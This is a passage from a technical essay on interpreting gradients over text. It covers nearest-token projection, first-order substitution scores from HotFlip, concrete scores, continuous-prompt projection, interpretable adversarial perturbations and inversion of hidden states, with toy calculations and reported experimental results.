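CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, provides more direct evidence because it recognises both objects and written words. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports an experiment that started from noisy grey images and adjusted the pixels to match a written prompt. Standard CLIP models produced mainly noise, while robust ones produced clearly recognisable features of the thing described. The image result therefore extends to targets given in words, although the output is still a picture. *Disentangling visual and written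 concepts in CLIP* (2022) found that images generated with CLIP's guidance sometimes include letters of the target word, so a gradient towards "goose" might produce features of the bird or letters from its name. A mathematical projection could reduce the lettering but not remove it completely.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that some of CLIP's attention heads, the components that move information between parts of an image, respond mainly to objects, while others respond mainly to printed text. One feature in the text group responded to both "Tamron" and "Tabor", names that share letters but little else. Printed text can mislead CLIP. In the paper's example, it labels a cat as a goose when the word "Goose" is printed over it. When Liu and colleagues redirected the text heads' attention away from the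 image patches, accuracy on pictures with misleading labels rose by up to 46.9%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by no more than about 1%. This suggests that, at least in CLIP, sensitivity to letter shapes is partly separate from sensitivity to what a picture shows.

For a classifier that judges reviews from images of their text, a recognisable gradient would most likely consist of letter strokes. Robust gradients do follow the shapes of handwritten digits, but a digit's shape determines its category. In a review, hundreds of words could replace "dreadful" and make the verdict favourable, and each would put its strokes in different places, so a gradient that combined them all would be too blurred to read. Words that look alike can also differ completely in meaning, as "now" and "not" do, so a small visual change does not imply a small change in meaning. A person could see praise in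 the gradient only if one word stood out clearly enough to read, and they would then be judging that word, just as they would with a ranked list of tokens.

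## Mathematical substitutes for a gradient over text

The gradient at a token's embedding is a direction, but no other token lies a small step along it. Nearest-token projection takes the step anyway and replaces the resulting vector with the closest token. A substitution score instead measures how much the model's output changes when one token replaces another, without using a direction. The concrete score applies the same idea to the probability of a text rather than the output of a classifier.

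A toy vocabulary of four words with two-dimensional embeddings shows how these substitutes differ. Let "good" be (1, 0), "great" (1.2, 0.4), "bad" (0.8, −0.5) and "table" (−0.5, 1.5). Suppose a review contains "good", and the gradient of the "positive" score at that word's embedding is $g=(0.2,\,1.0)$.

### Projecting back to the nearest token

Nearest-token projection takes a step of size $t$ from the current embedding $e_a$ and picks the token $b$ whose embedding is closest to the result:

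$$b=\arg\min_v\ \lVert e_a+t\,g-e_v\rVert.$$

A step of 0.1 from "good" leads to (1.02, 0.1), where the nearest word is still "good", so the text does not change. A step of 0.3 leads to (1.06, 0.3), where the nearest word is "great", as hoped. A step of 3 leads to (1.6, 3), where the nearest word is "table".

Expanding the squared distance explains this. It equals $t^2\lVert g\rVert^2-2t\,g\cdot(e_v-e_a)+\lVert e_v-e_a\rVert^2$, and the first term is the same for every token. The nearest token is therefore the one that maximises

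$$g\cdot(e_v-e_a)-\frac{\lVert e_v-e_a\rVert^2}{2t}.$$

The first part is a linear estimate of how much the swap would raise the score, and the second is a penalty on distance that shrinks as the step grows. In the example, the projection returns "good" for steps below about 0.23, "great" for steps between 0.23 and 2.83, and "table" for longer steps.

Halving the step in an image gives a fainter version of the same change, but with projection it can give a different word or no change at all. Projection still allows a search to follow the gradient repeatedly, as the generating sense of alignment requires, and it always returns real tokens. But a search that projects after every small step may never move, and if it projects only after many steps, the vector may by then be far from any token. *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (2022) describes a broader family of methods that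 sample in a continuous space and then convert the samples to discrete ones, and notes that they usually scale badly to high-dimensional problems. The toy numbers show only that projection can go wrong, and experiments on trained models are needed to measure how often this happens.

### Scoring a swap

Without the distance penalty, the expression above becomes the first-order substitution score, the same linear estimate that the gradient at the one-hot vector gives:

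$$(e_b-e_a)\cdot g.$$

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this score for text as a way to attack classifiers. The main target was a news classifier that processed articles character by character. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed its prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

The exact substitution score is $F(x')-F(x)$, where $x'$ is the text after the swap, so computing it requires running the model on $x'$. Scoring every possible swap exactly in a 20-token review, with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, would take 1,005,120 runs. The first-order version estimates all of these scores from one forward pass and one backward pass, which is why it remains in use. For example, *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses it to estimate how much each token of an answer contributed to a reward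 model's rating, with a neutral embedding as the replacement.

In the toy example, the first-order scores are 0.44 for "great", −0.54 for "bad" and 1.2 for "table". The first two have the sign a reader would expect, but the unrelated word comes top. A distant embedding can get a large score even if it lies in only roughly the right direction, because the estimate assumes that the slope at "good" continues unchanged all the way to "table". A Taylor expansion shows what this leaves out:

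$$F(x')-F(x)=g\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta+\dots,\qquad \Delta=e_b-e_a,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how the model's output curves. Suppose that the output curves downward equally in every direction, with $H=-I$, and that there are no further terms. The exact scores then put "table" last:

| Replacement for "good" | Squared distance | First-order score | Exact score if $H=-I$ |
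|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| bad | 0.29 | −0.54 | −0.69 |
| table | 4.50 | 1.20 | −1.05 |

Projection with step size $t$ gives the same choice as assuming a downward curvature of $1/t$ in every direction, so the step size is in effect a guess about how quickly the gradient stops being reliable.

For an image, a small enough step makes the linear estimate as accurate as one likes, since halving the step halves the linear term but quarters the quadratic one. A swap can't be shrunk this way because its length is fixed, and between one-hot vectors it is always $\sqrt2$. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) makes the more basic objection that formal derivatives do not exist in discrete spaces. It therefore calls the expansion technically invalid there and warns that methods based on it lack formal guarantees. *Discrete Guidance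 Matching* (2025) describes the approximation as inappropriate for discrete data.

Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues (2024), by contrast, argue in *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* that a network trained on discrete inputs is still a function of continuous numbers, so it can be differentiated, and that the approximation has often worked in practice. The two positions are compatible, because the network has a derivative even though a function defined only on strings does not. However, the theory doesn't limit how far the estimate can be from the true change.

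The gradient also reflects more than how a model treats text. Suppose we add to $F$ a smooth function that equals zero at every possible sequence of token embeddings but slopes steeply at the current one. The altered model would have the same outputs and exact scores as the original on every string, but its gradient and first-order scores would differ. Whether the gradient is legible therefore depends partly on how the network behaves between token embeddings, which no reader can check.

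### How well the estimate predicts the true change

Ebrahimi and colleagues judged the estimate by the attacks it produced. When they used it to guide a search over combinations of character changes, they fooled the news classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when they required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong answer. Some of the swaps with high estimated scores must therefore have had large real effects. But an attack needs only a few such swaps, so its success doesn't show that most of the ranking is right, as a person reading it would need.

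In *Make Text Unlearnable*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) looked for word swaps in film reviews that would lower the loss of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order. They compared the estimated and actual changes in loss. With a randomly initialised network, the loss fell by 0.0098, from 0.6931 to 0.6833, while the estimated drop was 0.0004. In two cases from a trained network, the actual drops were 0.3675 and 0.4191, and the estimates were 0.0012 and 0.0379. The estimates had the right direction each time but were about 11 to 300 times too small. Curvature may not account for all of the gap. Their formula uses the new word's embedding without subtracting the old word's, which changes the size of the estimate but not the ranking of replacements at one position.

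A test on a more recent language model found a weak but real signal in the gradient. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for prompts that strongly activate chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For 50 features, they took prompts from earlier searches and tried swapping in tokens from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest. A token near the top of the ranking was hardly more likely to help than one near the thousandth place, but the largest gains clustered near the top.

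Cardoso and colleagues also drew replacements at random from the entire vocabulary, and found more of the helpful ones at the favourable end of the gradient's ranking. When they drew replacements from the model's own predictions for the next word, many helpful ones were at the unfavourable end too. Most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens, which the estimate systematically undervalues. The ranking separates promising regions of the vocabulary from unpromising ones, but it is unreliable for individual tokens. Finding the top ten tokens meaningless would therefore not show that the model responds to meaningless tokens, because the exact scores might rank the vocabulary quite differently.

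Biologists have compared first-order and exact scores more systematically, because DNA and RNA have only four letters, which makes it feasible to score every swap exactly. *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments* (Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi, 2024) found that in genomic models, first-order scores resemble the exact ones about as closely as the exact scores of different models resemble one another. Valencia and Hendrix (2023) got less reassuring results in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*. They trained one network only to classify whether an RNA molecule codes for a protein, and another to predict part of the protein's sequence as well.

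The second network classified better, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.961 against 0.911. Its exact substitution scores were also more consistent between training runs, with a median correlation of 0.857 against 0.526, and more biologically plausible. For example, it reacted strongly to the loss of a start codon, the three letters that mark where a protein begins. Yet every gradient-based estimate that Valencia and Hendrix tried was much less accurate for this network than for the simpler one. A model can therefore respond to substitutions in ways experts find sensible while its gradient approximates those responses poorly. If the same is true of language models, tests based on the gradient alone would underrate the better ones.

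Valencia and Hendrix improved the estimate by averaging gradients taken at several points between the original sequence and one made up entirely of the new letter. The fundamental theorem of calculus explains why this should help. Averaging the gradient along the whole straight line between two embeddings gives the exact change:

$$F(x')-F(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla F\bigl(e_a+s(e_b-e_a)\bigr)\cdot(e_b-e_a)\,ds.$$

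Their version changes every position at once and, at its best settings, covers only a tenth or a quarter of the path, so it is still an approximation. It also takes more compute than a single gradient, though much less than exact scoring.

Nisonoff and colleagues tested whether the first-order estimate is good enough to steer a generator. They guided models of molecules, DNA and proteins towards chosen properties, once with exact scores and once with the estimate. The two performed about equally on DNA, and exact scores did as well or better on molecules. For proteins, exact scores matched or beat every alternative on seven of eight structures, and the estimate did best on the eighth. However, steering takes many small decisions, so errors in single scores may average out. Nisonoff and colleagues left text for future work.

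Researchers who study the inside of language models use the same linear estimate, which they call attribution patching, for a different kind of swap: replacing one component's activity with its activity on another prompt. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Li and colleagues found the opposite error. *AtP* (2024) identifies one reason the estimate misses some effects altogether. When an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a slight change barely moves that weight, so the gradient is close to zero even though a full swap may still redirect the head.

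Two studies from 2026 suggest that such errors follow a pattern. *When Attribution Patching Lies* predicts the largest errors where the quadratic term $\Delta^\top H\Delta$ dominates. On a task about keeping track of names, it predicts this for one small model, Pythia-410M, but not for GPT-2. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, four components of GPT-2 account for 80% of the error. Neither result is specifically about swapping input tokens, but a swapped token also passes through attention and every later layer, so the same causes should apply.

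### The concrete score

Image generators based on diffusion learn the gradient of log-probability, $\nabla_x\log p(x)$, which statisticians call the score. It points from any picture towards more probable ones. Meng, Ermon and colleagues (2022), in *Concrete Score Matching*, defined a counterpart for discrete data. One first chooses a set of neighbours $x_1,\dots,x_K$ for every input $x$. For text, these might be all the strings that differ from $x$ in one token. The concrete score is then the list

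$$c(x)=\left[\frac{p(x_1)-p(x)}{p(x)},\ \dots,\ \frac{p(x_K)-p(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

An entry of 0.25 means the neighbour is 25% more probable than $x$, and an entry of −0.9 means it is 90% less probable. No entry can fall below −1.

The definition gives back the ordinary score when the data are continuous. Let the neighbours of $x$ be the points $x+\delta\,\mathbf{e}_i$, each reached by moving a distance $\delta$ along one coordinate axis. Dividing the concrete score by $\delta$ and letting $\delta$ shrink gives

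$$\lim_{\delta\to0}\frac{p(x+\delta\,\mathbf{e}_i)-p(x)}{\delta\,p(x)}=\frac{1}{p(x)}\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial x_i}.$$

Meng and colleagues also proved that the concrete scores of all inputs determine the distribution, provided that a chain of neighbours links every pair of inputs. Adding 1 to an entry of the concrete score gives the ratio of a neighbour's probability to the input's own. Multiplying these ratios along a chain gives the ratio for any pair of inputs, and because all probabilities add up to 1, the ratios determine each probability. The concrete score therefore keeps all the information that the ordinary score holds about a distribution, and unlike the first-order substitution score, it involves no approximation.

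Diffusion models for text rely on the concrete score. Such a model learns to undo a process that gradually corrupts text, for instance by masking more and more tokens. To reverse the process, it needs an estimate of how many times as probable a partly corrupted text would be with a different token in a given position. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses "concrete score" for these ratios themselves, without subtracting 1. Nobody knows the true ratios for natural language, but a simple formula gives the ratios for a known original text. Averaging these over the originals that could have led to the corrupted text yields the ratios the model needs, so a network can learn them from examples. SEDD (score-entropy discrete diffusion) does so directly.

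If the corruption only masks tokens, *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) explains that the ratio simplifies further, to the probability that the masked position held the token in question, multiplied by a known factor that depends on the stage of the process. Learning the concrete score then amounts to learning to fill in blanks. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) traces the work from concrete score matching and SEDD to models trained with this simpler objective, including LLaDA and Dream, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters.

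In these models, the counterpart of the gradient is easy to read. For "a [blank] film", it is a list of words with their probabilities, and dividing the probability of "great" by that of "good" gives the ratio for replacing "good" with "great". But an ordinary concrete score describes which texts are common. It involves no category, so it doesn't describe what a classifier has learned to associate with a label, as perceptually aligned gradients do.

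### Bayes' theorem for a single swap

Bayes' theorem connects the two. For images, it expresses the gradient of the ideal classifier in terms of the gradients of log-probability, as in the cancellation argument of Srinivas and colleagues. For text, the same theorem states that $\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(x\mid y)+\log p(y)-\log p(x)$ for any label $y$ and any string $x$ with non-zero probability. Writing this down for the edited string $x'$ as well and subtracting one equation from the other removes $\log p(y)$:

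$$\log p(y\mid x')-\log p(y\mid x)=\bigl[\log p(x'\mid y)-\log p(x\mid y)\bigr]-\bigl[\log p(x')-\log p(x)\bigr].$$

The left-hand side is the exact substitution score of the Bayes optimal classifier, with $F=\log p(y\mid x)$. The first bracket is the logarithm of 1 plus an entry of the concrete score for texts with label $y$, and the second is the same quantity for texts regardless of label. The equation is exact for any two strings, however far apart their embeddings are, because it doesn't rely on derivatives or assume a surface.

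Suppose that only the four toy words can fill the blank in "a [blank] film", and that half of all reviews are positive:

| Word | Probability in positive reviews | Probability in all reviews | Probability that the review is positive | Exact score for replacing "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0 |
| great | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| bad | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.12 | −1.75 |
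| table | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.29 |

"Table" is 40 times rarer than "good" in positive reviews and 30 times rarer in reviews generally. Most of its rarity cancels, as the background of a photograph does in the continuous case, leaving a mildly negative score. Because "table" carries no information about the verdict, an ideal classifier's prediction only falls back towards the overall share of positive reviews, with no added penalty for nonsense.

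That is a drawback for generating text. Someone who wants a string that is both positive and plausible needs the first bracket alone, which is −3.69 for "table". Adding the change in the text's own log-probability to the classifier's score gives this bracket. The guidance method of Nisonoff and colleagues does this for diffusion models by multiplying the rate of each possible swap by $p(y\mid x')/p(y\mid x)$. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar rule and likewise offers the first-order estimate as a shortcut when the vocabulary is large.

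Real classifiers may differ most from the ideal on strings that are very improbable under every label. The training data barely constrain the ratio for these strings, so a network can give "a table film" almost any score without losing accuracy. Such strings correspond to the directions that lead off the surface for images. A text classifier that behaved like a robust image classifier would give them small scores, and give large scores only to swaps such as "good" to "bad".

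### Comparing scores with human expectations

A model's substitution scores can be compared with people's expectations because both $x$ and $x'$ are ordinary strings. A reader can say which is the more favourable review and roughly by how much, and the exact score is the model's measure of the same difference. The Bayes formula also provides a standard that doesn't depend on the model or its embeddings. Viewers of an image gradient, by contrast, can judge only whether a pattern resembles something, and they have no agreed number to estimate.

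A good score is sometimes a large one, however. Changing a single token is the smallest possible edit to a tokenised text, yet it can reverse the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that when "good" becomes "bad" in a short positive review, the model should predict a different label. To match human expectations, a model must therefore respond strongly to some swaps and hardly at all to others.

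Their experiment with a word-level film review classifier shows how the two can differ. They allowed only swaps between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and found 41 successful attacks, covering 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, a scathing review remarks that "Enigma" is a good name for such an obtuse film. Replacing "good" with "terrific" made the classifier call the review positive. The score has the sign one would expect from the words alone, since "terrific" is stronger praise than "good". But a reader can see that the praise is for the title, and would expect almost no change. A ranked list of replacement words would have looked legible here, and a reader would have to judge the complete sentence to find the mistake.

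### No single direction, and no fixed set of neighbours

A gradient can also be used to predict the effect of combined changes. Because it is linear, the effect of two small changes made together is the sum of their separate effects, so a few hundred numbers cover every direction. Substitution scores do not add up like this. In "the film was not good", replacing "not" with "very" makes the verdict more favourable, and so does replacing "good" with "bad", since "not bad" is mild praise. But making both changes gives "very bad", which is less favourable than the original.

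*Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) raises the same problem for sampling methods, where linear estimates miss interactions between positions, and scoring larger sets of changes soon takes too much computation. Ebrahimi and colleagues deal with it by computing a new gradient after each swap, so that the second estimate accounts for the first change. One can therefore still follow substitution scores step by step, but no single picture shows everything that would raise the classifier's score, and the final text can depend on the order of the swaps.

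The answer also depends on which texts count as neighbours, a choice largely fixed for images by their pixel representation. If neighbours differ by one substituted token, "a good film" and "a very good film" are not neighbours, because they differ in length. No chain of substitutions links them either, so the theorem of Meng and colleagues would not apply to texts of varying length unless insertions and deletions were also allowed. The choice of tokeniser matters too, because replacing "dreadful" with "splendid" takes one substitution if each word is a single token, but at least two changes if "dreadful" is split into "dread" and "ful", and the intermediate text may then be gibberish with a meaningless score.

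Meng and colleagues' theorem allows extra neighbours as long as the chains remain connected, and they found that adding some can help a model learn. Whole-word replacements or even paraphrases could therefore count as single edits, which would suit human readers better. But the gradient gives no direct estimate for an edit that changes the number of tokens, since it has no entry for a position that doesn't exist yet. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat an inserted character as a series of substitutions that shifts the remaining characters of the same word one place to the right. Each character that moves adds another estimate with its own error.

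## Experiments that turn continuous vectors back into words

A search that follows the gradient through embedding space usually ends at vectors that do not correspond to any token. Researchers have tried several ways of reading such vectors as text. The best-studied case is the continuous prompt, a sequence of freely optimised vectors given to a language model in place of token embeddings. To train one for sorting film reviews, a researcher puts perhaps 20 vectors in front of every review, keeps the model's parameters fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the vectors until the model gives the right labels. If the nearest tokens to the trained vectors spelled out something like "is this review favourable?", text would have a good analogue of the generating sense of alignment.

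### Prompts that project to unrelated text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest tokens can be almost anything. They trained continuous prompts to do a task and to resemble an unrelated text at the same time, by minimising

$$\ell(p;\mathcal D)+\gamma\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert p_i-e_{t_i}\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the task's examples $\mathcal D$. The second is the average squared distance between the prompt's $L$ vectors and the embeddings of a target text $t_1,\dots,t_L$ chosen in advance. The constant $\gamma$ balances the two, and Khashabi and colleagues found that 0.01 worked well throughout. To turn a prompt into text, they replaced each vector with the token whose embedding had the highest dot product with it, a slight variant of nearest-token projection.

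They used 62 target texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random extracts from a large text collection, including a line of C++ code. For each text, they trained prompts on five classification tasks with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and measured how much the projection's words overlapped with the target's.

| Task | Accuracy with no target text | Accuracy with a target text | Word overlap with the target |
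|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five ratings (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Kind of answer a question needs (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94% usually means that one word is wrong. One prompt projected exactly to the line of C++ and still rated film reviews with 50.5% accuracy, about as well as an unconstrained prompt. Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five accurate descriptions of each task and used them as targets. The average relative loss of accuracy was about 1.5%, the same as for unrelated text.

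The effect was stronger in larger models. On the two-rating film reviews, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Longer prompts also made it easier to satisfy both terms. With four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60%, but with 14 or more it was nearly complete.

Khashabi and colleagues attribute this to how projection divides the embedding space. Every vector in the region around a token projects to that token. The region contains infinitely many vectors, and a deep network can turn small differences between them into very different outputs. A prompt that does almost any task can therefore exist near almost any text.

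Adversarial images exploit the same weakness, and adversarial training reduces it in image classifiers. Khashabi and colleagues tested only ordinary GPT-2 models, so their experiment doesn't show whether a language model trained to resist small changes to its embeddings would also have such prompts.

The experiment shows that a prompt's projection need not describe what the prompt does, but it doesn't show that ordinary gradient steps lead to misleading text, because the second term pulled each prompt towards its target and the search began at the target's own embeddings. In some of the published failures, the task may instead have pulled a few vectors towards relevant words. In one prompt for the five-rating reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible", a common name for the lowest of the five ratings, also appeared in the middle of the C++ code. But another changed word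 was "GoPro", which has no obvious connection with film reviews, and there are too few examples to tell.

### What ordinary training produces

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with two competing terms on a large current model, although later work often cites the result. There is more evidence about the prompts that ordinary training produces. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, write that a projection should be faithful, meaning that the text captures what the vectors do, and scrutable, meaning that people can understand it. They describe ordinary continuous prompts as neither faithful nor scrutable. The nearest tokens are gibberish, and a model that receives those tokens instead of the vectors loses all the accuracy it had gained.

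They also tried PEZ, which computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens but applies it to the continuous vectors. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best continuous prompt reached 62% with T5-small, a small Google model, while PEZ reached 38%, the same as no prompt. This comparison is weak evidence about either method, because about 62% of the correct answers are "yes", so a model could get about 62% by always answering "yes" or about 38% by always answering "no".

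*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) got a different result with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both pictures and text. It trained one to three vectors to help the model locate objects in specialised images such as aerial photographs. Replacing each vector with its nearest token preserved most of the improvement, so projection was fairly faithful. But the vectors had started at the embedding of a single space character, and their nearest tokens remained close to that starting point, so the tokens evidently gave a reader nothing to interpret.

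Qwen3-VL converts image patches into vectors of the same length as its token embeddings, so the same learned vectors can also be compared with image patches. The nearest patches showed the object itself when the query left out its name, but not when the query included it. In this experiment at least, gradient descent found something recognisable among the continuous image inputs but not among the words.

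Other researchers have used a language model to describe the vectors instead of projecting them. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, introduced InSPEcT, a method that has a model put its own internal representations of a prompt into words. The resulting task descriptions were often accurate, and they became more faithful as the prompts performed better. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to do the translation, using thousands of continuous prompts, each paired with a description of its task.

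On new classification tasks, the translator named 80% of the correct labels on average. For a prompt that sorted sentences about musical instruments, it listed all five correct instruments but also three incorrect ones (harp, cello and banjo). InSPEcT named none of the correct labels on these tasks, even after a search for its best settings. When Kongsomjit and colleagues used the translations as ordinary prompts, the translations retained 32% of the original prompts' performance on average.

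The vectors therefore contain information about their task that nearest-token projection misses. But the fluency comes from a translator that has learned to write plausible task descriptions, so the results need to be compared with a control that lacks the vectors. The Qwen3-VL study included one. The researchers had the model describe the objects in each training picture with the learned vectors present, condensed the descriptions into a written instruction, and tested the unmodified model with that instruction. It scored 12.5 on a 100-point scale for locating objects, compared with 12.2 when they repeated the procedure without the learned vectors. The vectors improved the instruction for ten of the 20 image sets and made it worse for the other ten.

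### Restricting directions to existing words

A different approach is to prevent the vectors from moving in unreadable directions at all. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, did this during adversarial training, mainly with an LSTM that classified film reviews. The usual method moves every word's embedding along the gradient $g$ of the loss, in a direction that rarely points at another word. Sato and colleagues built each perturbation only from directions that lead from the current word $a$ to existing words:

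$$r=\sum_k \alpha_k\,d_k,\qquad d_k=\frac{e_k-e_a}{\lVert e_k-e_a\rVert}.$$

To save computation, they included only the nearest words, typically ten. Each weight $\alpha_k$ is proportional to the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows, which at the unperturbed text is

$$g\cdot d_k=\frac{(e_k-e_a)\cdot g}{\lVert e_k-e_a\rVert}.$$

This is the first-order substitution score divided by the distance between the two words. The word with the largest weight is the reading of the perturbation.

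The readings of the restricted perturbations look sensible. In a favourable review, the perturbation of "better" pointed towards "worse". In a second task, detecting grammatical errors, the perturbation of a wrongly used "practise" pointed towards the correct word, "play". For the usual, unrestricted perturbations, Sato and colleagues picked the word whose direction had the highest cosine similarity with the perturbation. This gave the misspelt "UNFORTUNETELY" for "practise" and "Analyze" for the end-of-review marker.

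The restriction probably causes most of this difference. An unrestricted perturbation is parallel to $g$, so ranking words by cosine similarity is the same as ranking them by $g\cdot d_k$. Both methods therefore choose the top word by the same formula, but the unrestricted method searches the whole vocabulary, while the restricted one searches only a few close neighbours of the original word. The restricted method is thus almost certain to choose a related word, whatever the network has learned. The two networks were also trained differently, which may have contributed to the difference.

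The network contributes only the choice within the shortlist, such as "worse" instead of some other neighbour of "better". Measuring how much this choice adds to readability would require showing people the gradient's choices next to random choices from the same shortlist. Sato and colleagues made a similar comparison, but only for accuracy. On film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB), training with randomly chosen neighbours gave an error rate of 6.69%, against 6.08% with gradient-based weights and 7.05% with no perturbation. The gradient therefore contains useful information about which neighbours matter to the classifier.

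A readable change can affect the prediction even when no person would expect it to. In a review that described "this sorry movie", changing "this" to "that" switched the prediction from negative to positive. The unrestricted perturbations were unreadable in the few published examples, even though they came from adversarial training in embedding space, the closest counterpart of the method that produces recognisable gradients in image classifiers.

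Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, objected that Sato and colleagues' perturbations can mix several directions and even point away from a neighbouring word. They let each word move in the direction of only one neighbour and removed the smallest perturbations, which left about three quarters of the words unchanged. Accuracy on IMDB reviews was 93.54%, almost the same as the 93.58% of both earlier methods.

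Barham and Feizi judged the quality of the perturbed reviews by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better. Perplexity was 117.93 for the original reviews, 122.53 with unrestricted perturbations, 123.86 with Sato and colleagues' perturbations, and 119.02 with Barham and Feizi's own. Their perturbations raised perplexity by 1.09, about a quarter of the 4.60 increase from unrestricted perturbations. That is roughly what one would expect from perturbing a quarter of the words, so the figures are weak evidence that the remaining changes are any more natural.

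Barham and Feizi also noticed that, with the best settings for all three methods, the perturbed vectors usually stayed closer to the original word than to any other, so nearest-token projection would have returned the original review. When the perturbation of "better" reads as "worse", the vector has therefore moved only slightly toward "worse", and the classifier may respond quite differently to the actual word.

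### Points between two words

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, studied how language models respond to inputs that lie between two words. They replaced a word in a question with a weighted average of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas", gradually shifting the weights from all apples to all bananas. They tested six open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families.

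The answers stayed coherent as the mixture shifted from apple to banana. Llama 3's answer to whether it was red moved smoothly from "yes" to "no", while its answer to whether it was a fruit was always "yes". When the researchers asked the models to repeat the word, they produced only tokens connected with apples or bananas, so the mixture was not just the embedding of a third fruit. Similarly, the models always identified a mixture of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, but their answer to whether it meowed depended on the proportions. Mixtures of logical operators such as AND and OR gave intermediate truth values.

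For Llama 3, Mistral, the first Gemma and to some extent Gemma 2, the most common answer for the mixture's colour was green, although apples alone gave red and bananas alone gave yellow. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas with its own colour, a concept that people do not have.

The result may have a simpler explanation, because some apples and all unripe bananas are green. Suppose a model gives red, green and yellow probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 for apples, and 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60 for bananas. Averaging these gives 0.30, 0.375 and 0.325, which puts green first without any new concept. But averaging can never raise green above the higher of its original values, so a clear peak in green's probability between the two fruits would favour Marro and colleagues' interpretation.

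On either explanation, the models respond in an orderly way to inputs that no reader can interpret. A person looking at a blend of two photographs sees a double exposure and can make out both. A reader can't inspect the midpoint between two embeddings this way. Projection would have to turn it into a single real word, and neither "apples" nor "bananas" would explain the answer "green".

The smooth answers between "apples" and "bananas" are also evidence against one of Patel and colleagues' explanations for unreadable prompts, which is that the space between tokens is jagged because training never covers it. This evidence is limited, because a straight line between two related nouns is an unusually favourable path. Gradient descent can leave such lines in any direction, and Kongsomjit and colleagues cite earlier work that found continuous prompts in regions separate from natural language.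 The model may behave less smoothly in those regions.

### Recovering text from hidden states

In one setting, continuous search leads back to readable text. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the smallest GPT-2 on ten-token extracts from web pages. They then tried to reconstruct the extracts using only the last layer's hidden states, the vectors that the network computes for each position.

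Their method recovers tokens from left to right. At each position, it feeds GPT-2 the tokens recovered so far, followed by a freely adjustable vector. Gradient descent changes this vector to bring the hidden state it produces closer to the recorded one. The method doesn't replace the vector with a token until the search ends. It then lists the nearest tokens, runs the model on each in turn and accepts the first that reproduces the recorded hidden state.

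| Maximum steps per token | Nearest tokens checked | Number of extracts | Extracts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | up to 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | up to 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | up to 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

The last figure exaggerates the gradient's role, because 10,000 tokens are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, and checking the whole vocabulary would find the right token without any gradient. The first row is a better test, since 100 candidates are only 0.2% of the vocabulary, and it shows that the search was clearly heading towards real tokens. Recovering 35% of ten-token extracts means that each token was right about 90% of the time when the preceding tokens were right. On sentences from Wikipedia, the exact recovery rate was only 10%, or about 79% per token.

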